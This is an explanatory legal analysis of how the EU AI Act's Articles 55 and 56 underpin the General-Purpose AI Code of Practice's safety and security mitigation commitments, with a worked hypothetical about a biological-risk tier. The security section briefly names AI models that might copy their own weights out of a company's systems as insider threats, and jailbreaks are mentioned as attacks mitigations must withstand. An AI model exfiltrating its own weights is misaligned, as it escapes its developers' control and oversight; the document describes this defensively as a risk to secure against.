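# The legal basis in the EU AI Act for the Code of Practice's technical risk mitigation commitments

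## Article 56 and the task given to Working Group 3

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and came into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, but one chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable of these models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and they may show that they do so by relying on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

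Four working groups drafted the Code. Working Group 3, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was responsible for technical mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. The legal basis for these measures is in Article 55 of the Act, which sets out providers' duties, and Article 56, which provides for codes that explain those duties in detail.

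### The models, their providers and the regulators

Article 55 binds only providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's most regulated class of model. Under *Article 51*, a model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *Recital 111* treats this figure as an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

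The number of providers covered by the systemic-risk part of the Code matters because measures that suit Google could overburden a small company whose model passes the compute threshold. The chairs who drafted that part assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, as they explained in a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to address this, for instance by updating the threshold.

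Article 3(65) defines systemic risk itself. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reprinted the definition and built their list of risks on it. It has three elements, and a risk has to meet them all:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
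- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through the companies that build on a model and on to their customers.

The condition about capabilities considerably narrows which risks count as systemic. On a plain reading, a risk that a far weaker model would also pose is not systemic, and Article 55 gives no basis for requiring anyone to mitigate it.

A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The Act covers providers wherever they are based, including American companies (Article 2, as it stands in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises providers. The Office and the Commission are hard to tell apart legally, since Article 3(47) treats every reference to the Office as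 a reference to the Commission. The AI Board brings together representatives of the Member States and advises on the Act.

### Why the Act has codes at all

Codes of practice were added to the AI Act only in the final negotiations between the EU institutions, which left no public record. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which looked like a gap after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The Council, where the national governments sit, wanted to extend the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, and the European Parliament wanted to write specific duties for such models into the law, but neither proposed codes of practice.

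Their most likely origin is a joint paper by the French, German and Italian governments from November 2023. According to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which draws on a Reuters report, the three supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, then the usual term for large general-purpose models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported from the same paper that the governments opposed statutory regulation of these models and offered the codes for an interim period in place of "untested norms". The link is an inference from the timing and the similarity of the idea.

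If the paper was the source, the Act adopted about half of its proposal. The Act imposes statutory duties on providers but leaves the detail to codes until there are harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies and references in the Official Journal. Such standards take years to write, and the duties were to apply from 2 August 2025. The chairs, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), likewise described the Code in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard arrives.

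### What Article 56 requires of a code

Article 56 of the EU AI Act addresses most of its instructions to the AI Office and the Board, and hardly any to the people who write or sign a code. The Office "shall encourage and facilitate" codes, and the Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that the codes have certain contents. These provisions require effort rather than a guaranteed result. The article does not list permitted or forbidden mitigations.

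Article 56(1) contains one substantive instruction, which is to take account of international approaches. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, interpreted this to include standards and metrics from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models. They listed the G7 Code of Conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments among their inputs. The instruction was useful to Working Group 3 because Europe had few technical benchmarks of its own. In the second draft, the chairs set the level of protection for model weights at SL3, a security level defined by the American research organisation RAND.

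Under paragraph 2, the codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Those in Article 53 concern documentation and copyright and apply to general-purpose models more widely. The phrase "at least" sets a minimum and no maximum, but it does not expressly permit a code to demand more than the two articles do. The paragraph then lists four specific issues. Points (a) and (b) concern documentation and the summary of training data, and point (c) concerns the identification of the systemic risks and their sources. Point (d) matters most for mitigation because it covers the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing those risks.

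Point (d) requires the measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take into account their severity, their probability and the ways in which they emerge along the value chain. The last condition matters for technical mitigations because a provider that keeps its model behind its own interface can filter inputs and outputs, but loses that control once other people can download the weights. The chairs acknowledged in the third draft that commitments might need to differ for models with freely released weights, because their providers have different tools.

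From the start, the chairs used a three-part test of proportionality: a measure should be suitable for its purpose, necessary for it, and no more burdensome than the purpose justifies. In the first draft, they suggested "if-then" requirements as one way to apply this test. For example, if an assessment finds that a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain mitigations must be in place. Point (d) therefore gave Working Group 3 a reason to scale mitigations to the risk rather than apply a uniform list to all models.

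Under point (c), the list of systemic risks that mitigations address belongs in the codes. But in a notice it inserted into the second draft, the AI Office wrote that systemic risk is a fundamental notion of the Act and has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code. Parts of the chairs' list might therefore belong in the Office's own guidelines, so the boundary between the Code and the Commission's other instruments was still unsettled halfway through the drafting.

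Under paragraph 4, codes should state their objectives clearly and contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". They should also take account of all interested parties, including affected persons. Under paragraph 5, participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results. The indicators and reporting commitments must reflect differences in participants' size and capacity.

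Article 56 calls for indicators only "as appropriate", so the chairs were free to drop them. Under the second draft, a provider would have tracked the percentage of access points to its unreleased weights that had the specified security controls, with a target of 100%. That draft had no indicator for safety mitigations, perhaps because nobody knew what to measure; the chairs wrote that the field had few established solutions. By the third draft, they had dropped every indicator, told stakeholders not to expect any in the final text, and sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

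The Code's final text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, keeps the allowance for company size mostly in the reporting commitments. Small and medium-sized enterprises may give less detail in their reports to the AI Office, and a recital cites Article 56(5) as the basis for exempting them from some reporting commitments. The commitments on safety and security mitigations contain no comparable allowance, though the same recital allows simplified compliance where that is proportionate. This fits the Act, since a model's danger does not depend on the size of the company that made it.

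### Who may take part, and the fallback if a code fails

Paragraph 3 distinguishes between participants and supporters. The AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models, and the relevant national authorities, "to participate" in drawing up a code. Civil society, industry, academia, downstream providers (companies that build on another company's model) and independent experts "may support the process". In practice, the AI Office had the independent experts draft the code, a role the article does not provide for. Providers kept a privileged position through dedicated workshops with the chairs. National authorities played no part, as none was yet operational. Everyone else contributed mainly through meetings and written comments. The chairs counted 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

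Under paragraph 9, if no code was final by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could lay down "common rules" for carrying out Articles 53 and 55. It would have done so by implementing act, a binding measure that carries out a law but may not amend or supplement it. A committee of Member State representatives would have voted on the draft act. The common rules could have covered every issue in paragraph 2, including proportionate risk management. No company has to sign a code, but common rules would have bound them all, so even a provider that disliked the drafts had some reason to help finish the code. The Commission never needed this power, which remains in the EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act from 27 July 2026.

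### The working groups and the calendar

The AI Office set up four working groups. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Working Group 2 the assessment of systemic risk, Working Group 3 technical risk mitigation, and Working Group 4 governance, including responsibility inside the company and incident reports. Bengio, a professor in Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, chaired Working Group 3, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Privitera as working on AI risk management in Germany and Rajkumar as a co-founder of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

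The Act does not divide Article 55 in this way. The article sets out four duties, on model evaluation, systemic risks, serious incidents and cybersecurity, and a single point contains both "assess" and "mitigate". Groups 2 and 3 were therefore working from the same short provision. The division was an administrative convenience and is weak evidence of what the legislators meant by mitigation.

Article 56(9) required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force. The chairs presented their first draft on 14 November 2024. Working group meetings followed in the week of 18 November, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and the second draft came out on 19 December, five weeks after the first. The chairs warned that they might not yet have got to the parts they had left unchanged. The third draft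 appeared on 11 March 2025, and the European Commission still promised a final text in May in its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

That text arrived on 10 July, ten weeks late. The delay had no evident legal effect, because Article 56 attaches no consequence to missing the May deadline and the date that mattered, 2 August, was still three weeks away.

### Which measures were Working Group 3's

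The early drafts show fairly well which measures came from Working Group 3. The first two drafts group measures under headings that match the working groups' titles, including "Technical risk mitigation", the title of Working Group 3. The third draft drops these headings and combines Groups 2, 3 and 4 in one section. In the final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists all nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups on a joint title page.

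| Text | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations | Also under Working Group 3's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Sub-Measure 12.1 | Sub-Measure 12.2 | Safety and Security Reports (Measure 13); development and deployment decisions (Measure 14) |
| *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Commitment 11 | Commitment 12 | Development and deployment decisions (Commitment 13) |
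| *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Commitment II.6 | Commitment II.7 | No group headings |
| Samwald and colleagues | Commitment 5 | Commitment 6 | No group headings |

Some of Working Group 3's material moved during drafting. The reports on each model's risks began under the group's heading, but the second draft placed them outside any group's heading. The decision whether to proceed with a model ended up in Commitment 4 of the final chapter, next to the criteria for acceptable risk. Other groups' material is just as likely to have moved into Working Group 3's sections. Parts of the final chapter therefore cannot be attributed to individual groups. The chairs cannot clarify who wrote what, because they signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

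Commitments 5 and 6 are nonetheless the right place to look for the technical mitigations. They continue the two items listed under Working Group 3's heading from the beginning, with the same subject and nearly the same titles. In the second draft, the chairs also offered providers a model outline for a safety framework, the document in which a company sets out how it manages systemic risk. They matched "technical risk mitigations" only to the commitments on safety and security, and listed development and deployment decisions separately.

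## Article 55 and the mitigation commitments built on it

Commitments 5 and 6 both rest on Article 55(1), a single short paragraph. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk has four duties:

- Under point (a), it must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the provider must document the tests.
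- Under point (b), it must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, along with their sources, whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- Under point (c), it must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- Under point (d), it must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

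Points (b) and (d) of Article 55(1) are the basis for the technical mitigations, but neither names a specific measure. The Digital Omnibus did not change either point. The version on EUR-Lex contains no amendments between Article 50 and Article 56(6).

### What the recitals add

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles. Recitals have no binding force of their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by an independent information site. A provider therefore cannot infringe a recital, but a court deciding whether a provider's security was "adequate" would probably consult recital 115.

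*Recital 110* of the Act gives examples of systemic risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to harmful bias and disinformation. It also lists factors that influence these risks, including how a provider releases its model and how easily others can remove the guardrails. The Code names a narrower set of four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories consider most of the other risks case by case.

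*Recital 114* mainly adds guidance on timing. Providers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market, mitigate risks continuously, and take "appropriate measures" over the model's whole lifecycle. Article 55 does not use the words "lifecycle" or "continuously", and Commitment 5 takes its lifecycle wording from this recital.

Recital 115 is more concrete because it deals with security. It lists threats, such as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and things to secure, such as weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. It states that protection should extend over the lifecycle "if appropriate". Commitment 6 omits this qualification, although signatories may still phase in their security measures as a model becomes more capable.

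### Matching the duties to the commitments

Each of the ten commitments in the Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a line headed "legal text" that lists the provisions behind it. All ten lines cite Article 55(1), but none specifies a point within it, so the match below between duties and commitments is an inference from their wording.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Main commitments | Recitals in the "legal text" line |
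|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model | 3 (risk analysis) | 114 |
| (b) Assess systemic risks | 2 (identification), 3 (analysis), 4 (acceptance) | 110 for Commitment 2, 114 for Commitment 3, none for Commitment 4 |
| (b) Mitigate systemic risks | 5 (safety mitigations) | 114 |
| (c) Report serious incidents | 9 (incident reporting) | 114 and 115 |
| (d) Protect the model and its infrastructure | 6 (security mitigations) | 114 and 115 |

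The other four commitments concern the safety framework, reports on each model, responsibility inside the company, and documentation, and they serve several duties at once. In the Code's glossary, these commitments and incident reporting are "governance mitigations", so the general term "systemic risk mitigations" covers much more than the technical measures.

Commitment 4 has the least legal support of the ten commitments. It cites only Article 55(1), and the word "acceptable" does not appear in that article or in recitals 110, 114 or 115. Yet Commitments 5 and 6 both depend on Commitment 4, because each is meant to make systemic risks "acceptable".

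### Only systemic risks, and only models

Everything in the chapter applies only to systemic risks, which must above all be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. How strictly to read "specific" is unsettled. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs urged the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that reading, the provider of a model that had fallen well behind the frontier would have little to mitigate. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, who edits the commentary, said that many of the most consequential provisions it covers have more than one reasonable reading.

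Article 55 can also leave out a dangerous model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a model for designing proteins, and describes restricted access as a typical mitigation for biological risk. But it concludes that the current rules do not seem to allow the classification that would make Article 55 apply. One obstacle is the European Commission's guidelines. According to the summary in the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A chatbot with extensive knowledge of biology can meet that test more easily than a specialised biology tool.

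Article 55 is also limited to models and does not regulate AI systems, the products that companies build around models. A recital of the Code repeats this limit but adds that providers should take into account the software and computing power that a model is likely to have available. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties also continue to apply when a provider builds its model into a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which applies the chapter to systems that act with some independence, likewise reads it as requiring tests of what a model can do in practice, including after it is built into a system.

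A provider must therefore expect its model to end up inside agents with access to tools, and must choose its safeguards accordingly. The Code cannot impose duties on another company that builds such an agent. It can only encourage the provider to help that company, for instance by offering it safety tools. The Digital Omnibus has put most systems made by the same company as their model under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, but the rules for those systems remain separate from Article 55.

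### Commitment 4: the provider defines acceptable risk

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but does not specify how much they must reduce them. It sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no test for when a provider has done enough. Under Commitment 4, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them and then has to apply them.

For each systemic risk, the signatory defines tiers, which are levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but a signatory may use different criteria for any other risk that tiers do not suit. The safety framework must also outline the mitigations each tier would require and estimate when the signatory will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far.

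When it applies these criteria, the signatory must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the testers failed to draw out its full abilities, or users find a way around the mitigations. The Code does not fix the size of the margin. It also accepts risk ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of numerical estimates.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must not proceed until it has dealt with it. The signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations under Commitments 5 and 6, and repeat the assessment. Article 55 contains no such express rule. The nearest equivalent in the Act is Article 93, which allows the Commission to request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission may also request that a provider restrict,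 withdraw or recall a model.

Leaving the criteria to providers has drawn criticism. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code requires measurable tiers but gives too little practical guidance on using them to manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria included explicit risk tolerances, and overall scores were low. The study calls its benchmark aspirational, so low scores do not show a breach of the Code, but they suggest that companies setting their own limits have so far defined them loosely.

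In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Andrea Palumbo objects to the Act itself, arguing that duties of this type hand political choices to private companies. Palumbo tests these duties against EU case law on the delegation of powers. If Palumbo is right, more precise tiers in the Code would not have solved the problem, because they would have moved the choice from the companies to a group of appointed experts who also had no mandate from the legislature to make it.

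### Commitment 5: "appropriate" safety mitigations

Commitment 5 has only one measure. Under Measure 5.1, a signatory implements safety mitigations that are "appropriate", taking into account how it releases and distributes the model. The measure then gives eight kinds of mitigation as examples:

- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests
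- staging access, for instance by admitting only vetted users at first
- offering safety tools to other companies
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- techniques for safe interaction among AI agents
- other emerging techniques, such as ways to make a model's reasoning transparent

No signatory has to use any particular item on this list, and the final item leaves the list open. This structure follows from point (b), which requires mitigation without prescribing a method. Recital 114 gives examples, such as risk-management policies, monitoring after release and cooperation along the value chain, but it names no particular safeguard to build into or around a model.

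Measure 5.1 contains one firm requirement. Mitigations must be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) or attacks that retrain the model. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so a filter that any determined user can get around is not an appropriate mitigation, however carefully the provider built it. The signatory must judge what is "sufficiently" robust, but it must also test its mitigations under attack and describe their limitations to the AI Office.

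The glossary also defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. A recital of the Code adds that appropriate measures will "often" have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Article 55 applies the state-of-the-art standard only to model evaluation. The Code's drafters extended it to mitigation, but only in a recital and with the qualifier "often".

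### Commitment 6: security measures with substitutes

The security commitment is much more specific than point (d), which calls for "adequate" protection. That word leaves the means open but implies that protection is judged against some threat. Measure 6.1 therefore requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" stating which attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any others the signatory expects.

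In the glossary, the outside attacker is roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. These professionals already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target company. A hostile intelligence service could spend far more, and the Code requires protection against one only if the signatory expects such an attack. Insiders include dishonest employees and AI models, which might copy their own weights out of the company's systems.

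Measure 6.2 refers to Appendix 4 for the means, which sets 25 objectives in five groups: general security, protection of unreleased parameters (the model's weights), control of the software and people with access to them, insider threats, and checks that the security works. Each objective comes with default measures. For instance, the default for preventing access to stored parameters is encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated security chip. The default for preventing unnecessary access through software is explicit authorisation for each person and program, which the company reviews at least every six months.

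A signatory may replace a default measure, for example because its computer systems work differently, as long as the substitute achieves the same objective and the signatory justifies it in its report to the AI Office. Appendix 4 therefore fixes the objectives but lets signatories change the methods, whereas Measure 5.1 offers only examples. The Act partly supports this difference, since recital 115 lists threats, assets and types of control for security, and recital 114 has no comparable list of safety techniques. Another reason is probably that companies have encrypted data for decades, while methods for making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests are still new.

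Unlike point (d), Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. The exemption covers more closed models as stronger open models become available.

The exemption's legal effect is less certain. The Code can release a signatory from a commitment but not from Article 55, so an exempt model still needs "adequate" protection. The provider would have to argue that very little protection is adequate when theft adds hardly any risk. Recital 115 supports this argument because it ties security controls to "the risks involved". The Code also does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A closed model could be weaker than an open one at most tasks but better at biology, and an exemption for it would be hard to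 defend.

### An example: a model that reaches a biological-risk tier

Suppose an invented signatory, Larkfield, has trained a model named L5 and plans to offer it through its own interface. Under Larkfield's framework, a model reaches a biological-risk tier if people without laboratory training can use it to solve 50% of a set of planning tasks that stand in for work on weapons. In the test, they solve 44% with L5. Larkfield applies a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it treats L5 as having reached the tier. Under the framework, the risk at that tier is unacceptable without further mitigations.

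| Step | What the Act requires | What the Code adds | What Larkfield chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk (Commitment 4) | Evaluation by state-of-the-art methods and assessment of systemic risks, under points (a) and (b) | Biological risk is always on the list; measurable tiers; a safety margin; no release while the risk is unacceptable | The tasks, the 50% line, the ten-point margin and the consequences of reaching the tier |
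| Add safety mitigations (Commitment 5) | Mitigation of the risk, under point (b) | Mitigations that are appropriate and withstand attack; tests of how well they work | Filters on L5's outputs, training to refuse dangerous requests, and fuller access for vetted biologists |
| Secure the model (Commitment 6) | Adequate protection of L5 and its physical infrastructure, under point (d) | A Security Goal that covers at least the glossary's attacker and insiders; the 25 objectives | Adding foreign intelligence services to the goal; a different way of storing encryption keys |
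| Decide on release (Commitment 4) | Continued compliance with Article 55(1), but no separate release decision | A new round of assessment; a report to the AI Office with the reasons for going ahead | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Larkfield's most important choice is the 50% line. Another signatory could set its line at 70% and release an identical model with fewer safeguards, if it could justify that figure. The AI Office would see the justification, because signatories must submit their framework and their report on the model. But the commitments don't require signatories to wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model. The report is due only by the time of release, and the Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the signatory submits a shorter interim version.

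Larkfield would have fewer options if it wanted to publish L5's parameters, since it would lose its filters and vetting, and others could retrain the model to stop refusing. Because Measure 5.1 takes the release strategy into account, Larkfield would need mitigations that still work after publication, such as removing hazardous material from the training data, which might mean training the model again. If tests showed the risk was still unacceptable, Commitment 4 would rule out publishing the parameters. If the risk was acceptable, Larkfield could publish them, and its security commitment for L5 would end that day.

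## Why following the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Even if Larkfield, the invented signatory, keeps every commitment for its model L5, the AI Office could still find that it has infringed Article 55. A presumption of conformity would make that finding harder, because the Office would have to treat Larkfield as compliant until it could show otherwise. EU product law attaches this presumption to harmonised standards. Article 55(2) does not extend it to codes of practice, although the paragraph is so clumsily worded that some lawyers have read it the other way.

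### The three sentences of Article 55(2)

Under the first sentence of Article 55(2), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, providers of models with systemic risk "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet the four duties in paragraph 1, "until a harmonised standard is published". The word "may" makes reliance optional. Because a provider uses the Code to "demonstrate" compliance, the Code is one accepted form of evidence, and a signatory still has to comply with Article 55 itself.

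The legislators may not have considered how the time limit would apply if the first standard covered only model evaluation. Read literally, the limit would then end every provider's right to rely on the Code, even for cybersecurity, where there would still be no standard. It makes more sense to read it as ending reliance only for the duties that the standard covers. Recital 117 of the Act supports this reading, since it refers to a standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable to cover "the relevant obligations".

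Under the second sentence, providers that comply with European harmonised standards receive the presumption of conformity "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". That sentence does not mention codes.

The third sentence requires any provider that does not follow "an approved code of practice" or does not meet a harmonised standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Taken literally, the "or" means that missing either one is enough to trigger this duty. Every signatory would then have to show alternative means today, because no harmonised standard exists, and the first sentence would be pointless. The legislators must have meant providers that do neither. Recital 117 fits this reading, as it offers alternative means to providers that have no code or standard available, or that choose not to use one.

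Article 53(4) has the same three sentences for the duties on documentation and copyright, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. The other two chapters of the Code therefore have the same legal effect as the Safety and Security Chapter.

### What three providers would have to show

All three providers below answer to the Commission, which includes the AI Office, but they differ in what they have to show the Commission.

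| Provider | What it must show | What the Commission can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory of the Safety and Security Chapter | That it keeps its commitments, mainly through its safety framework and its reports on models and incidents | Find that its measures fall short of Article 55 all the same |
| Non-signatory | What it does instead, and why that is adequate for each of the four duties | Reject the method, or ask for more information |
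| Follower of a future harmonised standard | That it complies with the standard | Rebut the presumption with evidence, or examine duties that the standard leaves out |

Suppose the AI Office suspects that users can bypass the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons. A signatory would cite its own test results and Measure 5.1, which requires mitigations to be sufficiently robust against attack. The Office would then mostly assess whether the filters meet that requirement. If they did, the Office would find it awkward to demand more, because it had already found the Code adequate. But it could still conclude that the signatory had not mitigated the risk as point (b) of Article 55(1) requires.

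A non-signatory would first have to explain why filters are the right measure and what level of robustness it considers enough. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such providers carry out a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in a code that has passed its adequacy assessment. The Code can therefore serve as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it.

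By contrast, if a harmonised standard set a test for filters and the provider's filters passed it, the Office would have to presume that the provider complied, and would need evidence to conclude otherwise.

These differences are smaller than they look. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, so a non-signatory is not presumed to have infringed it. A non-signatory must still explain how it complies, and the Commission would find it easy to act against one that had no explanation.

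### The argument that the Code does give a presumption

The legal scholar Martin Ebers took the opposite view in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), published while the Code was in its third draft. Ebers wrote that compliance with the Code would create a presumption of conformity, "similar to harmonized standards", once the Commission adopted it by implementing act. The second sentences of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), on which he bases this claim, do not support it because they concern only standards.

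Two arguments for a presumption are better than the one Ebers gives. First, under the third sentence, providers who follow either an approved code or a harmonised standard don't have to show alternative means of compliance. If the two have the same consequence there, they might have the same consequence elsewhere. Second, the original Act allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" by implementing act. General validity must have been meant to add something to an ordinary finding of adequacy, and a presumption is an obvious candidate.

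Both arguments fail because of the second sentence. The legislators dealt with codes and standards in the same short paragraph but attached the presumption only to standards, so they probably did not want codes to have it.

The Code is drafted under a looser procedure than harmonised standards, which is another reason to read the Act as giving it less legal force. The European standards bodies follow a procedure set out in a separate regulation. A Verfassungsblog article criticises the drafting of the Code for resting on Article 56 alone, with hardly any procedural rules. Ebers therefore urged the Commission to scrutinise the draft rigorously before deciding whether to adopt it.

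Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired Working Group 1, holds that adherence to the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it. The authorities still have to judge each case. The Code's objectives also state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The caveat supports Peukert's side less than it first appears to. A presumption that the Commission can rebut is not conclusive evidence either, so someone who believed in the presumption could accept the whole caveat. The second sentence of Article 55(2) and recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus are much stronger support. Under that recital, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital cannot bind a court, but the Parliament and the Council adopted this one, and it concerns exactly these codes.

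Peukert's reading is therefore the better one. The dispute also no longer matters in practice for the present Code. Ebers expected the presumption to follow from an implementing act, but the Commission never adopted one and no longer has the power to do so. Even on Ebers's reading, then, following the Code has never given anyone a presumption of conformity.

### The two routes in the original Article 56(6)

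The original Article 56(6), which Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows alongside the changes, had two procedures for giving a code legal effect. Under the first, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published their assessment of its adequacy. Under the second, the Commission could "approve" the code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". A committee of Member State representatives would have had to vote on that act.

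The Act never specified what effect general validity would have. It might have made the code the only accepted way to show compliance, including for non-signatories. That would have made a voluntary code nearly binding, which may be why the legislators required a vote.

The Commission and the Board used the first procedure and published their assessments on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the Commission concluded that the Code met the adequacy requirements of Article 56(6) and noted that the Board would issue a separate assessment and that the Code remained open to monitoring, evaluation and adaptation. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) describes the Commission's document as an opinion and the Code as non-binding.

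An adequacy assessment concerns the text of a code. The Commission and the Board looked at whether the Code's commitments cover the duties in the Act, but could not judge in advance how each company would carry out those commitments. This matters for technical mitigations because signatories make many of the important choices themselves. Larkfield's 50% line for biological risk, for instance, is not in the Code, so the adequacy assessment did not cover it.

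It was less clear whether an adequate code was also an "approved" one, as the third sentence of Article 55(2) requires. The original Article 56(6) used the verb "approve" only for the second procedure. During the drafting, the Commission seemed to read the word the same way. Its answers to frequently asked questions linked the Code's use as a means of demonstrating compliance to approval by implementing act. But in guidelines published eight days after the Code, the Commission said that providers could demonstrate compliance by adhering to a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate.

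Good arguments support the later view. The first sentence of Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on codes without mentioning approval. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also separates approval from general validity. A supervisory authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission may then decide to give it general validity. Still, the later view was convenient for the Commission, which would otherwise have had to put the Code to a committee vote within three weeks.

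### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the second procedure. It listed the deletion among the amendments in its explanatory memorandum, which the Council of the European Union published, but gave no reason in that entry. The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces the whole of Article 56(6).

| | Original Article 56(6) | Since 27 July 2026 |
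|---|---|---|
| Who assesses adequacy | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
| Who monitors whether codes meet their objectives | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission and the Board, with the Commission also responsible on its own |
| Approval by implementing act, with general validity | Possible, after a committee vote | No longer possible |

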